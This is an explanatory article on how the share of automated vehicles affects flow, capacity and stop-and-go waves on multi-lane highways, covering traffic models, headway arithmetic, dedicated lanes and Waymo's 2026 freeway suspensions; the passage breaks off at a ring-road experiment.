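# How the share of automated vehicles among human drivers changes flow and collision risk on multi-lane highways

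## Highway traffic shared by human and automated drivers

Mixed traffic is highway traffic in which people drive some of the vehicles and automated systems control the rest. It already exists. Carmakers have sold adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle ahead, since the 1990s, and in late 2025 driverless cars began carrying the public on freeways in a few American cities. Because cars stay in use for many years, human drivers and automated systems will share highways for decades, and the proportion of each will shift slowly. Traffic engineers call the percentage of vehicles that are automated the penetration rate, or more plainly the share.

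It is hard to predict how a rising share of automated vehicles will affect traffic. An automated vehicle may be more attentive than the driver it replaces, but it takes up more road if it keeps a longer gap, and it can hold up the next lane if it never makes room for merging cars. Whether these effects speed up or slow down traffic overall depends on how traffic behaves when the road is nearly full.

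### Flow, density and speed

Flow is the number of vehicles that pass a fixed point in an hour. Density is the number of vehicles on a kilometre of road at one moment, and speed is the average speed of those vehicles. In steady traffic the three obey a simple relation:

flow = density × speed

A lane with 20 vehicles per kilometre moving at 100 km/h has a flow of 2,000 vehicles per hour. This corresponds to a time headway (the time between the fronts of two successive vehicles passing a point) of 3,600 / 2,000 = 1.8 seconds.

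In a nearly empty lane, drivers travel at the speed they like, and flow grows in proportion to density. As more vehicles enter, drivers get in one another's way and slow down a little, but flow still rises because the extra vehicles outweigh the lost speed. Flow peaks at the density where the two effects balance, and this peak is the lane's capacity. Beyond that density, the loss of speed outweighs the extra vehicles, and flow falls until traffic stops. Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2008), in *Agents for Traffic Simulation*, calculate that traffic stops at about 143 vehicles per kilometre, for cars five metres long standing two metres apart.

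Engineers call this curve the fundamental diagram. It implies that a lane can carry the same flow in two very different conditions. A flow of about 1,300 vehicles per hour might be 12 vehicles per kilometre travelling at 108 km/h, or 65 vehicles per kilometre at 20 km/h. Anupriya, Graham and colleagues (2021) note in *Revisiting the empirical fundamental relationship of traffic flow for highways* that detector readings scatter widely on the crowded side of the curve, partly because weather, driver behaviour and the mix of vehicles affect flow and density together.

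Measured peak flows differ from road to road. *Control of a lane-drop bottleneck through variable speed limits* (2013) gives about 2,300 vehicles per hour per lane for traffic that is still flowing freely. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) used drones to film a section of an urban expressway in Nanjing where entering and leaving vehicles cross paths, and recorded a maximum five-minute flow of 2,080 vehicles per hour per lane (*Capacity drop accounting for microscopic vehicle interaction effects*).

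A bottleneck is a place, such as an on-ramp or a lost lane, where demand first exceeds capacity. When traffic breaks down there and a queue forms, the flow out of the queue is usually lower than the flow the same spot carried a few minutes earlier. This capacity drop makes jams outlast the surge of traffic that caused them. *A Second Order Model of Capacity Drop at Expressway Lane-Drop Bottlenecks* (2025) puts the drop at roughly 10%. Han and colleagues cite measurements from 3% to 18%, and Anupriya and colleagues tabulate studies with drops ranging from about zero at a San Diego on-ramp to 25% on the M6 in Britain.

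Anderson and Davis averaged several hundred days of data from three Californian bottlenecks and found no capacity drop after excluding accidents, lane closures and bad weather. Anupriya and colleagues object that Anderson and Davis dated the start of each queue by when upstream speed fell below 30 miles per hour, which may not be when the queue formed. They accept the criticism that engineers have tended to rely on a few days of observation per site. Most measurements still support a capacity drop, but its size at any particular on-ramp is far less certain, which matters for claims that automation would remove it.

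Han and colleagues identify late restarts as the cause. A driver who has just braked, often because someone changed lanes in front, is sometimes slow to accelerate again, which opens a gap ahead of the car. Two drivers in the Nanjing footage lagged by about 3.5 and 4.2 seconds. At the site's peak flow a vehicle passed every 1.7 seconds, so such a lapse can waste room for two vehicles, although a second lapse further down the road may absorb part of the loss. An automated vehicle that always pulled away promptly would leave fewer of these gaps, but automated vehicles do not necessarily do so.

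### Four things "automated" can mean

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) keeps a set speed on a clear road and a set time gap behind another vehicle. It relies only on the car's own sensors, usually radar or a camera. The driver picks the gap from a few settings, decides when to change lanes and has to keep watching the road.

Cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) adds a radio link to adaptive cruise control (ACC). The vehicle ahead transmits data such as its acceleration, so the follower can start braking before its own sensors could detect that the gap is closing. The follower can therefore keep a shorter gap.

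The other two kinds are named after levels on a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. The scale runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (driverless anywhere). ACC alone is Level 1; combined with automatic steering it is Level 2, and the driver must still supervise. At Level 3, conditional automation, the system does all the driving under certain conditions and the person may look away, but must take over when prompted. At Level 4, the vehicle drives itself within a defined area and set of conditions, and must bring itself to a safe stop if something goes wrong, without prompting a person to take over. A vehicle's level does not determine whether it communicates by radio, so a Level 1 car may have CACC while a driverless car may have no radio link to nearby vehicles.

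In a study of adaptive cruise control (ACC), "30% automated" should mean that 30% of vehicles have ACC switched on, since a car with ACC turned off is a human-driven car. Drivers using ACC still make every lane change themselves, and the effect on flow depends on the gap setting they choose.

A vehicle with CACC can keep the short gap only when the vehicle ahead transmits. If 30% of vehicles have CACC and are scattered at random, each has a 30% chance of following another, so only 9% of all vehicles (0.3 × 0.3) travel at the short gap. At a share of 60%, 36% do. These percentages are higher when automated vehicles travel directly behind one another, and fitting transmitters to human-driven cars would also raise them.

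The share of Level 3 vehicles under automated control can change along the road. If the system hands control back to the driver at roadworks or in heavy rain, a share of 30% on the open highway may fall close to zero at the bottleneck, where it matters most. With a 30% share of Level 4 vehicles, software decides when nearly a third of the vehicles on the road change lanes, yield or merge, as well as how closely they follow the vehicle ahead.

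### What is on highways in late 2026

ACC is by far the most common of the four and comes with a great many new cars. The share of vehicles under ACC control at a given moment is lower than the share fitted with it, but the size of the difference is unknown because neither sales records nor ordinary roadside detectors show whether a driver has switched the system on. CACC has stayed largely in test fleets, and carmakers have offered Level 3 on only a few models.

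Alphabet's Waymo robotaxis are the best-documented Level 4 vehicles on American freeways. Walford (2026), in *No Mo’ Waymo on California Freeways CA DMV Bans Waymo Fwy Driving*, reports that Waymo opened freeway rides to the public around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. On 18 May 2026, seven of its cars drove between the cones into freeway lanes closed for construction. Waymo stopped freeway service that month, recalled 3,871 driving systems and changed the software. It resumed service in late July, but its robotaxis currently carry no passengers on American freeways.

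Waymo had another incident on 5 November, when three of its cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Effective 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless vehicles from every freeway in the state, saying they posed an "imminent hazard to public safety". The order became public on 17 November, and Waymo confirmed the same day that it had halted freeway rides in its other markets too. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five of the company's 13 operating areas where it had been using freeways: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

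Waymo's service on city streets continues, as does its freeway testing with trained specialists behind the wheel, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and it has given no timeline. Waymo has since issued two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the filings describe 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. As of 30 November the closed-lane problem had no finished fix, and the remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways.

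Even if all of those cars returned to the freeway, they would be a tiny share of traffic. A freeway with four lanes in one direction, at 2,000 vehicles per lane per hour, carries 8,000 vehicles an hour that way, so Waymo's entire national fleet would amount to about 34 minutes of one-way traffic on one busy road. No highway has ever carried traffic that was even 30% driverless. Researchers can put a few automated vehicles on a test track or a public road and measure what the cars behind them do, but they have to rely on simulation to study the effect of a high share on a multi-lane highway with ramps and thousands of vehicles.

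### How a microsimulation works

A microsimulation moves each vehicle separately, using its position, speed, lane and a set of rules. The program repeats a cycle that typically covers 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. In the cycle Kesting and colleagues describe, the program identifies each vehicle's neighbors, applies road features such as speed limits and lane closures, computes every vehicle's acceleration, carries out lane changes, moves the vehicles forward, adds new vehicles at one end of the road and removes others at the far end, and records virtual detector measurements. The rules don't specify capacity or travel time, which result from interactions between vehicles, much as they do on a real road.

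One widely used rule for acceleration is the Intelligent Driver Model, or IDM, which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000) set out in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*. In its usual form it consists of two equations:

acceleration = a · [ 1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s∗/s)² ]

s∗ = s₀ + v·T + v·Δv / (2·√(a·b))

Here v is the vehicle's speed, s is the gap to the vehicle ahead from bumper to bumper, and Δv is the closing speed, positive when the follower is faster. The quantity s∗ is the gap the driver would like to have at that moment. The remaining symbols describe the driver and the vehicle, and Kesting and colleagues suggest these values:

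| Symbol | Meaning | Normal driver | Timid driver | Aggressive driver | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₀ | speed the driver wants on an empty road (km/h) | 120 | 100 | 140 | 85 |
| T | time gap the driver wants behind another vehicle (s) | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| s₀ | gap at a standstill (m) | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| a | maximum acceleration (m/s²) | 1.4 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| b | comfortable braking (m/s²) | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

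The exponent 4 controls how acceleration tapers off as the vehicle nears the speed its driver wants; modellers usually leave it alone.

In the first equation, s is huge on an empty road, so the last term becomes negligible and the vehicle accelerates until v reaches v₀. As the actual gap shrinks towards s∗, the last term grows and the acceleration falls below zero. If a normal driver is 70 metres behind another car and both are doing 100 km/h, the wanted gap is about 44 metres and the driver accelerates slightly, at 0.2 m/s². If the car ahead is doing only 80 km/h, the closing-speed term raises the wanted gap to about 90 metres and the driver brakes at 1.6 m/s², which is firm but ordinary.

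The IDM handles one lane. To model the choice between lanes, many simulations add a rule called MOBIL, short for "minimizing overall braking induced by lane changes". MOBIL first rules out any lane change that would force the new follower, the vehicle that would end up directly behind, to brake harder than a fixed limit of about 4 m/s². It then calculates the driver's gain, which is the acceleration the IDM would give in the new lane minus the acceleration in the present one. The driver changes lanes if this gain exceeds the acceleration that the affected neighbours would lose, multiplied by a politeness factor. A factor of zero means the driver ignores everyone else, and a factor of one means he counts a neighbour's loss as fully as his own gain. Suppose a lane change would increase the driver's acceleration by 0.5 m/s² and reduce the new follower's by 0.8 m/s². With a politeness factor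 of 0.5, the follower's loss counts as 0.4 m/s² and the driver changes lanes; with a factor of one, he stays in his lane. A small extra bias can represent the duty to keep right.

These rules deliberately exclude crashes. Under the IDM, simulated drivers brake as hard as they must to avoid hitting the vehicle in front, and MOBIL inherits that caution. Kesting and colleagues say that when collisions do occur in such a program, because of an unstable model or an impossible starting position, they have no explanatory or predictive power. Safety studies therefore count close calls, using measures such as time to collision. The rules also leave out perception. Simulated vehicles receive lane closures as data from the program, whereas the Waymo cars got into trouble because they had to recognise one.

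Confidence in the other results depends partly on how well the model reproduces real traffic, which has been tested reasonably well for human drivers. Treiber and colleagues examined about 100 breakdowns on German freeways, then simulated representative cases on sections up to 13 kilometres long. They gave the model only the flows and speeds measured at the two ends of each section and adjusted a single parameter, T. The model reproduced the kinds of congestion recorded by detectors between the ends, including stop-and-go waves that travel backwards at about 15 km/h. The agreement was qualitative, and the simulations used identical vehicles in a single lane. The same test can't be run for traffic that is 60% driverless, because no such traffic exists to record.

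Parameter values are less certain. The original IDM paper set the maximum acceleration at 0.73 m/s², which takes a car from rest to 100 km/h in 45 seconds. Eight years later, Kesting and two of the three original researchers used 1.4 m/s² for a normal driver, which cuts the time to 23 seconds. Both values are defensible for everyday driving, though they differ by about a factor of two. The settings for automated vehicles are even less certain because few of these vehicles exist yet.

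Modellers often simulate automation by giving some of the vehicles a different time gap T, and perhaps a higher acceleration a and less variation between vehicles. Alternatively, they replace the IDM in those vehicles with the control law of a particular ACC system. T has the largest effect on the peak of the flow curve. For a lane of identical cars with the normal driver's other values, the IDM equations give a peak of roughly 1,840 vehicles per hour when T is 1.5 seconds, about 2,520 when T is 1.0 second, and about 1,450 when T is 2.0 seconds, a gap that a cautious ACC user might select.

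## Following distances and road capacity

In dense traffic, the number of vehicles a lane can carry depends on how closely they follow one another:

capacity (vehicles per hour) = 3,600 / mean time headway (seconds)

Automated vehicles raise a lane's capacity if they shorten the mean headway across all vehicles in the lane at peak flow, and reduce capacity if they lengthen it.

A headway is longer than the gap a driver selects on an ACC system, because it also includes the time taken to travel the length of a car and the few metres of clearance the system keeps even at a standstill. With a five-metre car, two metres of clearance and a setting of 1.5 seconds, the headway is about 1.75 seconds at 100 km/h. At 36 km/h it is 2.2 seconds, because the same seven metres take longer to cover. Flow therefore drops from about 2,050 to 1,640 vehicles per hour at the same setting.

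### Who follows whom

Since CACC shortens the gap only behind a vehicle that transmits data, the order of the vehicles affects capacity. *Signal Timing Optimization for Mixed Connected Automated Traffic* (2025) describes a design in which each vehicle receives the spacing, speed and acceleration of several connected vehicles ahead. A single human-driven car among them interrupts this flow of data, and the headway often grows.

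Three headways are enough for a simple model. A human driver keeps h_H behind any vehicle. An automated vehicle keeps h_AH behind a human driver and h_AA behind another automated vehicle. Suppose that a share p of the vehicles is automated and that they travel in random order. Human-driven vehicles make up 1 − p of the traffic. Each automated vehicle has a chance of 1 − p of following a human driver, so automated vehicles behind human drivers make up p(1 − p), and automated vehicles behind other automated vehicles make up p². The mean headway is

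h(p) = h_H·(1 − p) + h_AH·p(1 − p) + h_AA·p²

Capacity returns to its all-human value when h(p) equals h_H. Subtracting the human drivers' part from both sides and dividing by p leaves

h_AH·(1 − p) + h_AA·p = h_H

The left side is the headway an automated vehicle keeps on average. The break-even share is therefore the share at which the average automated vehicle follows exactly as closely as a human driver:

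p* = (h_AH − h_H) / (h_AH − h_AA)

A break-even share, at which mixed traffic has the same capacity as all-human traffic, exists between 0 and 100% only if automated vehicles keep longer headways than people do when following a human driver and shorter ones when following each other. Below that share, automated vehicles reduce capacity, and the loss is greatest at half the break-even share.

The table gives the capacity of one lane, in vehicles per hour, when human drivers keep a headway of 1.8 seconds and automated vehicles keep 2.0 seconds behind human drivers. It covers three values for the headway that automated vehicles keep behind each other.

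| Share of automated vehicles | h_AA = 1.0 s | h_AA = 1.6 s | h_AA = 2.0 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 10% | 1,989 | 1,982 | 1,978 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,974 | 1,957 |
| 50% | 2,182 | 2,000 | 1,895 |
| 80% | 2,727 | 2,113 | 1,837 |
| 100% | 3,600 | 2,250 | 1,800 |

With a 1.0-second headway, capacity returns to its level with only human drivers when automated vehicles make up 20% of traffic. With a 1.6-second headway, the share needed is 50%, and with a 2.0-second headway, capacity does not return to that level at any share.

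The dip in the first column is 11 vehicles per hour, far too few to distinguish from normal variation in detector readings. The slow rise in capacity matters more, since at a 50% share the lane has gained only 182 of the 1,600 extra vehicles per hour that full automation would bring. At that share, only a quarter of following pairs consist of two automated vehicles.

The last column represents ordinary ACC, which keeps the same headway behind every vehicle. As the share of ACC vehicles grows, capacity either rises throughout or falls throughout, depending on how closely people drive on that road. Schroeder, Morgan and colleagues (2022), in *Capacity Adjustment Factors for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, found both outcomes in simulations for ten American states. On a modern freeway in good conditions, with a capacity of 2,400 vehicles per lane per hour, human drivers keep a headway of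 1.5 seconds, and ACC lowered capacity. Where narrow lanes, trucks, hills or bad weather had already cut capacity to 1,800, human drivers keep a headway of 2.0 seconds, and ACC raised capacity. An ACC headway of about 1.8 seconds could produce both results, although Schroeder and colleagues think steadier driving probably helped on the poorer road.

Their main simulations gave vehicles CACC, with an average gap of 0.71 seconds inside a platoon (a string of vehicles that follow one another at the short gap), 2.0 seconds between platoons, and at most ten cars in each. The resulting gains look very different from road to road:

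| Share of CACC vehicles | All-human capacity 2,400 | All-human capacity 2,100 | All-human capacity 1,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +2% | +2% | +15% |
| 40% | +7% | +10% | +27% |
| 60% | +13% | +25% | +40% |
| 80% | +22% | +37% | +60% |
| 100% | +33% | +52% | +78% |

When all vehicles are automated, however, all three roads carry about 3,200 vehicles per lane per hour, because human drivers' headways no longer affect capacity. The percentage gain is larger on some roads only because their starting capacity was lower. A predicted capacity increase of 78% therefore depends as much on the road's current capacity as on the automated vehicles.

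If every platoon had ten cars, the average gap would be 0.84 seconds, and a lane at 100 km/h would carry roughly 3,500 vehicles per hour rather than 3,200. Presumably many platoons in the simulation were shorter. Vehicles that have to change lanes also reduce the gain. On sections where entering and leaving vehicles cross paths, full CACC raised capacity by 37% when a fifth of the traffic was crossing and by 34% when two-fifths was.

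Schroeder and colleagues advise planners to use these figures for "what-if" scenarios. Regulators, carmakers or passengers may insist on longer gaps than the simulations used, and equipment will sometimes fail.

### Clustering

Automated vehicles need not travel in random order. Ghiasi, Hussain and colleagues (2017), in *A mixed traffic capacity analysis and lane management model*, represented the order as a Markov chain, a sequence in which the type of each vehicle depends only on the type of the one before it. Lyu, Guo and Roncoli (2026), in *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic*, use a version with a single extra number, the clustering intensity O. The chance that an automated vehicle follows another one becomes

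q = p + O·(1 − p)

When O is 0 the order is random, and q is simply the share. When O is 1 the two kinds of vehicle travel in separate blocks. Negative values push the order towards strict alternation. The mean headway is now

h(p, O) = h_H·(1 − p) + p·[h_AH·(1 − q) + h_AA·q]

Capacity returns to its starting value when q, the chance of following another automated vehicle, reaches p*. This is the earlier break-even condition with q in place of p. Because q is never smaller than the clustering intensity O, there is no dip in capacity when O equals p*.

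If human drivers keep a headway of 1.8 seconds, and automated vehicles keep 2.0 seconds behind human drivers and 1.0 second behind one another, a clustering intensity of 0.2 is enough to remove the dip in capacity at low automated shares. At a share of 10%, this clustering raises an automated vehicle's chance of following another from 10% to 28%, the average unbroken string of automated vehicles from 1.1 to 1.4, and capacity from 1,989 to 2,009 vehicles per hour. If automated vehicles keep 1.6 seconds behind one another, removing the dip takes an intensity of 0.5. If they keep 2.0 seconds behind every vehicle, the order of vehicles does not affect capacity.

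The order of vehicles affects capacity most when automated and human-driven vehicles are equally common. With the same three headways and an automated share of 50%, strict alternation gives 1,895 vehicles per hour, random order 2,182 and separate blocks 2,571. Alternation falls below the all-human capacity and separate blocks are well above it, so capacity can't be forecast from the share alone.

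Ghiasi and colleagues worked out the exact conditions under which capacity rises or falls with the share of automated vehicles and how much they cluster. They conclude that researchers should examine actual headways before assuming that capacity will be higher. Their model covers any share and any degree of clustering, and Lyu and colleagues apply it to headways from recorded traffic.

In the three-headway model, people follow every vehicle at the same distance. Li, Zhu and colleagues, in *Unveiling traffic capacity in the mixed HV and CAV environment*, published in March 2026, drop that assumption and let a human driver's headway depend on the vehicle ahead. When platoons can be of any length, clustering raises capacity if this inequality holds:

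human behind human + automated behind automated < human behind automated + automated behind human

With the headways used above, the left side is 1.8 + 1.0 = 2.8 seconds and the right side is 1.8 + 2.0 = 3.8 seconds, so clustering increases capacity. With other headways, clustering could reduce it. Suppose people followed automated vehicles at 1.5 seconds, perhaps because they trusted them to brake gently, while automated vehicles followed each other at 1.9 seconds. The left side would be 3.7 seconds and the right side 3.5 seconds, so the road would carry more traffic with the vehicles mixed than with them grouped.

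Li and colleagues also limit the length of platoons. When a platoon is full, the next automated vehicle starts a new one and leaves a longer gap. If that vehicle follows at 2.0 seconds and the rest at 1.0, a fully automated lane would carry about 3,270 vehicles per hour with platoons of ten and 2,880 with platoons of four, compared with 3,600 with no limit.

### Headways in recorded traffic

The headways so far are illustrations or simulation settings, but Lyu and colleagues estimated theirs from recordings of real vehicles. They collected more than 10 million four-second stretches of one vehicle following another. Their sources include Waymo and Lyft test vehicles and OpenACC, a collection of tests of cars with ACC. The vehicles in the study do not cooperate by radio, so the results do not apply to CACC.

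The researchers fitted the Intelligent Driver Model to each stretch, treating the four pairings of human and automated vehicles separately. They then trained a statistical model to produce realistic driver settings for a given pairing and speed. From those settings they calculated the headway each pairing would settle into at 10, 20 and 30 m/s (36, 72 and 108 km/h).

At 36 km/h, automated vehicles kept longer headways than human drivers, whichever kind of vehicle was in front, so a lane of automated vehicles carried less traffic than a lane of human drivers. At intermediate shares, the long headways of automated vehicles behind human drivers lowered flow further, though clustering recovered part of that loss. At 72 and 108 km/h, automated vehicles kept shorter headways than human drivers, and flow rose with their share.

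The clearance at a standstill probably explains part of the reversal. Across all speeds, the fitted clearance averaged 4.9 metres for automated vehicles following one another and 2.4 metres for human drivers following one another. The extra 2.5 metres take a quarter of a second to cover at 36 km/h but less than a tenth of a second at 108 km/h.

The same study simulated all-human, mixed and fully automated traffic on a single-lane ring road, raising the density step by step. Higher shares of automated vehicles raised the peak flow with driver settings for 72 or 108 km/h, but brought no clear improvement with settings for 36 km/h. Once the road was crowded enough for speeds to fall, fully automated traffic had the lowest flow of the mixtures compared at every setting, and strings of automated vehicles tended to amplify speed disturbances.

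Automated vehicles that follow in this way increase road capacity when traffic is moving well and reduce it in a jam. They might delay the start of congestion, but they would not help drivers already in the queue. Lyu and colleagues identify the low-speed headway as the setting to examine, although shortening it has to be weighed against safety and comfort.

The comparison between speeds has a serious weakness, because slow and fast driving are often recorded in different places. Lyu and colleagues warn that headways may be shorter at higher speeds partly because those recordings were made on highways. The type of vehicle may differ as well. If much of the slow driving comes from robotaxis in town and much of the fast driving from ACC cars on motorways, the reversal could partly reflect a difference between two kinds of automation. Recordings of the same automated vehicles on one highway,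 in free flow and in a jam, would separate the effect of speed from those of location and vehicle type.

The long headways at low speed are still plausible, because cautious software and large standstill gaps would both produce them. The size of the effect is less certain, and the study leaves out lane changes, merging and bottlenecks.

### Controllers that learn to follow

Today's headways may change as software is updated. Kumar, Chakraborty and Peruru (2026), in *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow*, tested a controller that had learned to follow other vehicles by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to a score. The score rose with efficient spacing and low fuel use, and fell with short times to collision, jerky driving, speeding and crashes. The controller trained by following the recorded movements of 938 lead vehicles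 from a Californian freeway. It controls only speed and has no radio link.

The researchers then simulated a line of vehicles behind a lead car whose speed varied between 0 and 90 km/h. They used the Intelligent Driver Model for the human-driven vehicles and gave both these and the automated vehicles a target time gap of 1.5 seconds.

| Share with learned controller | Capacity (vehicles per hour) | Change |
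|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,596 | – |
| 25% | 1,609 | +0.8% |
| 50% | 1,614 | +1.1% |
| 75% | 1,632 | +2.3% |
| 100% | 1,716 | +7.5% |

Capacity never falls as the share of automated vehicles rises, but 70% of the gain comes between shares of 75% and 100%. Since all vehicles had the same target gap, the gain must come from how the controller follows the vehicle ahead. Kumar and colleagues attribute it to smoother driving, with less unnecessary braking and acceleration, and argue that the remaining human drivers limit the benefit at lower shares.

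Changing the time gap between vehicles affected capacity more than replacing human drivers did. In traffic driven entirely by learned controllers, Kumar and colleagues assigned one time gap to 60% of the vehicles and split the rest equally between two others. Capacity was 1,773 vehicles per hour when the majority kept a 1.0-second gap and 1,508 when it kept a 2.0-second gap. This difference of 265 vehicles per hour is more than twice the 120 gained by replacing every human driver.

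All of these figures come from one lane behind one simulated lead car. The all-human value of 1,596 vehicles per lane per hour is also well below the 2,080 to 2,300 measured on the real roads described earlier. The experiment is better evidence that a learned controller can follow smoothly without losing capacity than of a gain of exactly 7.5%.

### Dedicated lanes

Reserving a lane for automated vehicles clusters them, so that each one follows another. *Traffic Flow Characteristics and Lane Use Strategies for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, a 2021 simulation paper, found that concentrating connected vehicles in one lane made headways more uniform even when only part of the traffic was automated. It also found that the steadier density of connected vehicles reduced the loss of radio messages.

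Compared with random order, complete sorting shortens the mean headway by

p(1 − p)·(h_AH − h_AA)

With headways of 2.0 and 1.0 seconds, sorting vehicles by type saves 0.25 seconds when automated vehicles make up 50% of traffic, but only 0.09 seconds when either type makes up just 10%. The formula assumes that each type can be given road space in proportion to its numbers, but a road authority can only reserve whole lanes. On a road with two lanes in each direction, a dedicated lane takes half the space whether automated vehicles make up 5% of the traffic or 50%.

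*Traffic Simulation Analysis Method for Mixed Flow* (2026) reports a simulation of a Chinese Class I highway, which, unlike a freeway, can have intersections. Human drivers followed 1.5 seconds behind the vehicle ahead. Automated vehicles followed at 1.0 second in a platoon, using cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC), and at 1.2 seconds otherwise, using adaptive cruise control (ACC). Automated vehicles could enter or leave the inner lane freely, while human drivers had to stay in the outer one. The researchers raised the share of automated vehicles in steps of 5 percentage points, ran each case ten times, and repeated the simulation in steps of 1 point where the effect changed sign.

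The lane helped only when automated vehicles made up between about 18% and 52% of traffic. Within that range, it cut average delay by 15% to 22% and raised average speed by 12% to 18%. Those gains must apply to the middle of the range, because the effect falls to zero at both ends. Below 18%, the lane added 0.5 to 1.2 seconds of delay per vehicle. Between 55% and 75%, it slowed traffic very slightly, and above 75% the difference almost disappeared. Changing the headways by up to 10% moved the 18% and 52% limits by no more than about 2 percentage points.

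Below the range, there are too few automated vehicles to fill the reserved lane. At a share of 10%, human drivers make up 90% of the traffic but must use half the road, while the reserved half is nearly empty. Above the range, automated vehicles often follow one another even without a reserved lane. Many of them no longer fit in it and share the other lane with human drivers, much as they would on a road with no reserved lane. At a share of 100%, there are no human drivers to exclude, so the two arrangements are identical.

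The lower limit of 18% can apply only in fairly light traffic. By the headway formula, a lane of human drivers at 1.5 seconds carries at most 2,400 vehicles per hour. If those drivers are 82% of the traffic, their lane is full when the road's total flow reaches about 2,930 vehicles per hour, whereas two open lanes could carry about 5,000. At a share of 18%, a dedicated lane may therefore save time on a half-empty road but cause a long queue on a busy one.

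The same arithmetic gives a different answer when the aim is to carry as many vehicles as possible. With the headways from the Chinese simulation, reserving one of two lanes increases capacity only when the automated share is above about 58%. The gain peaks at around 4% when the share is 60% and then shrinks. On a freeway with four lanes in one direction, the threshold falls to about 30% because reserving one lane takes up only a quarter of the space. These estimates ignore lane changes and assume random order on the open road, but they show why there is no single share at which a lane should be reserved. Ghiasi and colleagues built their lane model to calculate the number of dedicated lanes from the demand, automated share, clustering and headways together.

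The headway arithmetic leaves out two factors. Lyu and colleagues point out that grouping automated vehicles helps only if they damp speed disturbances at the lane's operating speeds. Human drivers may also behave differently beside a reserved lane, a possibility that Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested with 63 people in a driving simulator in *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*. Since both the share of automated vehicles and the demand change over a day, *Traffic Simulation Analysis Method for Mixed Flow* proposes reserved lanes that an operator can switch on and off. On a two-lane road where 30% of vehicles are automated, the headway arithmetic suggests opening the reserved lane to everyone before total traffic reaches about 3,400 vehicles per hour, when the human drivers' lane is full.

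## How speed disturbances grow or die out

The headway arithmetic assumes that every vehicle holds a constant speed, but real drivers vary theirs. In a nearly full lane, a small change in speed can grow from car to car until vehicles far behind stop. Whether it grows depends on how each vehicle responds when the one ahead speeds up or slows down.

### From one touch of the brakes to a wave

Suppose a driver doing 100 km/h in dense traffic slows to 95 km/h for a few seconds. The driver behind reacts about a second later, when the gap has already shrunk, and has to drop slightly below 95 km/h to restore it. The third driver then has to slow even more, and the dip deepens from car to car down the lane. Cars at the front of the slow patch accelerate away while others join at the back, so the patch moves backwards along the road. Once the dip is deep enough for cars to stop, it is called a stop-and-go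 wave.

Such waves are often set off by lane changes, but they can also start without any lane change, ramp or hill. Sugiyama and colleagues showed this in 2008 when they asked people to drive round a circular track at an even spacing and waves still appeared.

### Gains multiply

A vehicle's gain is the size of the speed disturbance it passes on divided by the size of the one it receives. If the car ahead slows by 5 km/h and the follower slows by 5.05 km/h, the follower's gain is 1.01. *Increasing Traffic Throughput by Controlling Autonomous Vehicles at Low Penetration Rates* (Keane and Gao, 2019) calls a driving model string stable if the follower's speed swings less than the leader's, so its gain is below 1. A disturbance gradually disappears as it passes through a long line of such vehicles.

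Each vehicle responds to the speed change of the one ahead, so the gains multiply. A driver would not notice a gain of 1.01, but over 100 vehicles it compounds to 1.01¹⁰⁰ = 2.7, and a 5 km/h dip in speed becomes 13.5 km/h. The 300th car, which passes about ten minutes later at 1,800 vehicles per hour, would almost stop. With a gain of 0.99, the dip shrinks to 1.8 km/h after 100 vehicles.

Now mix two kinds of vehicle. Human drivers have a gain g_H above 1, and automated vehicles have a gain g_A below 1. In a line of N vehicles with an automated share p, the total gain is

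g_H^((1 − p)N) · g_A^(pN)

The disturbance leaves the line as large as it entered when this product equals 1. Taking logarithms and dividing by N gives

(1 − p)·ln g_H + p·ln g_A = 0

p* = ln g_H / (ln g_H − ln g_A)

Above the share p*, disturbances shrink on their way back through the traffic; below it, they grow. With g_H = 1.02 and g_A = 0.95, the threshold is 0.0198 / 0.0711, or about 28%. It moves a long way with either gain:

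| Gain of automated vehicles | Human gain 1.01 | Human gain 1.02 | Human gain 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 50% | 66% | 83% |
| 0.95 | 16% | 28% | 49% |
| 0.70 | 3% | 5% | 12% |

If automated vehicles have a gain above 1 themselves, no share makes disturbances die out. Automation then only changes how fast they grow.

The calculation is linear, so it applies the same gain to a disturbance of any size, which can be right only for small ones. A gain of 1.01 per car would turn the 5 km/h dip into one of 268 km/h at the 400th car, which is impossible for a car travelling at 100 km/h. In real traffic, growth levels off as the waves get large.

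A vehicle's gain also varies with its speed and with the frequency of the disturbance, so a car may absorb a sharp tap on the brakes but amplify a slowdown that lasts a minute. Strictly, the combined gain has to stay below 1 at every frequency. The formula also leaves out the new disturbances that drivers and lane changes constantly add, and it gives only the size of the disturbance at the end of the line. If 72 human drivers are followed by 28 damping vehicles, the disturbance ends up about as large as it began, but it is four times as large when it reaches the first damping vehicle.

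### One controlled car on a ring

Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, repeated the circular-track experiment with one car under special control. In each run, 21 or 22 cars drove for 7 to 10 minutes on a single-lane track 260 metres around. The researchers told the drivers to act as if in rush-hour traffic and to catch up whenever a gap opened, so that nobody would smooth the waves on purpose. They switched on the control after a wave had persisted for at least 45 seconds.

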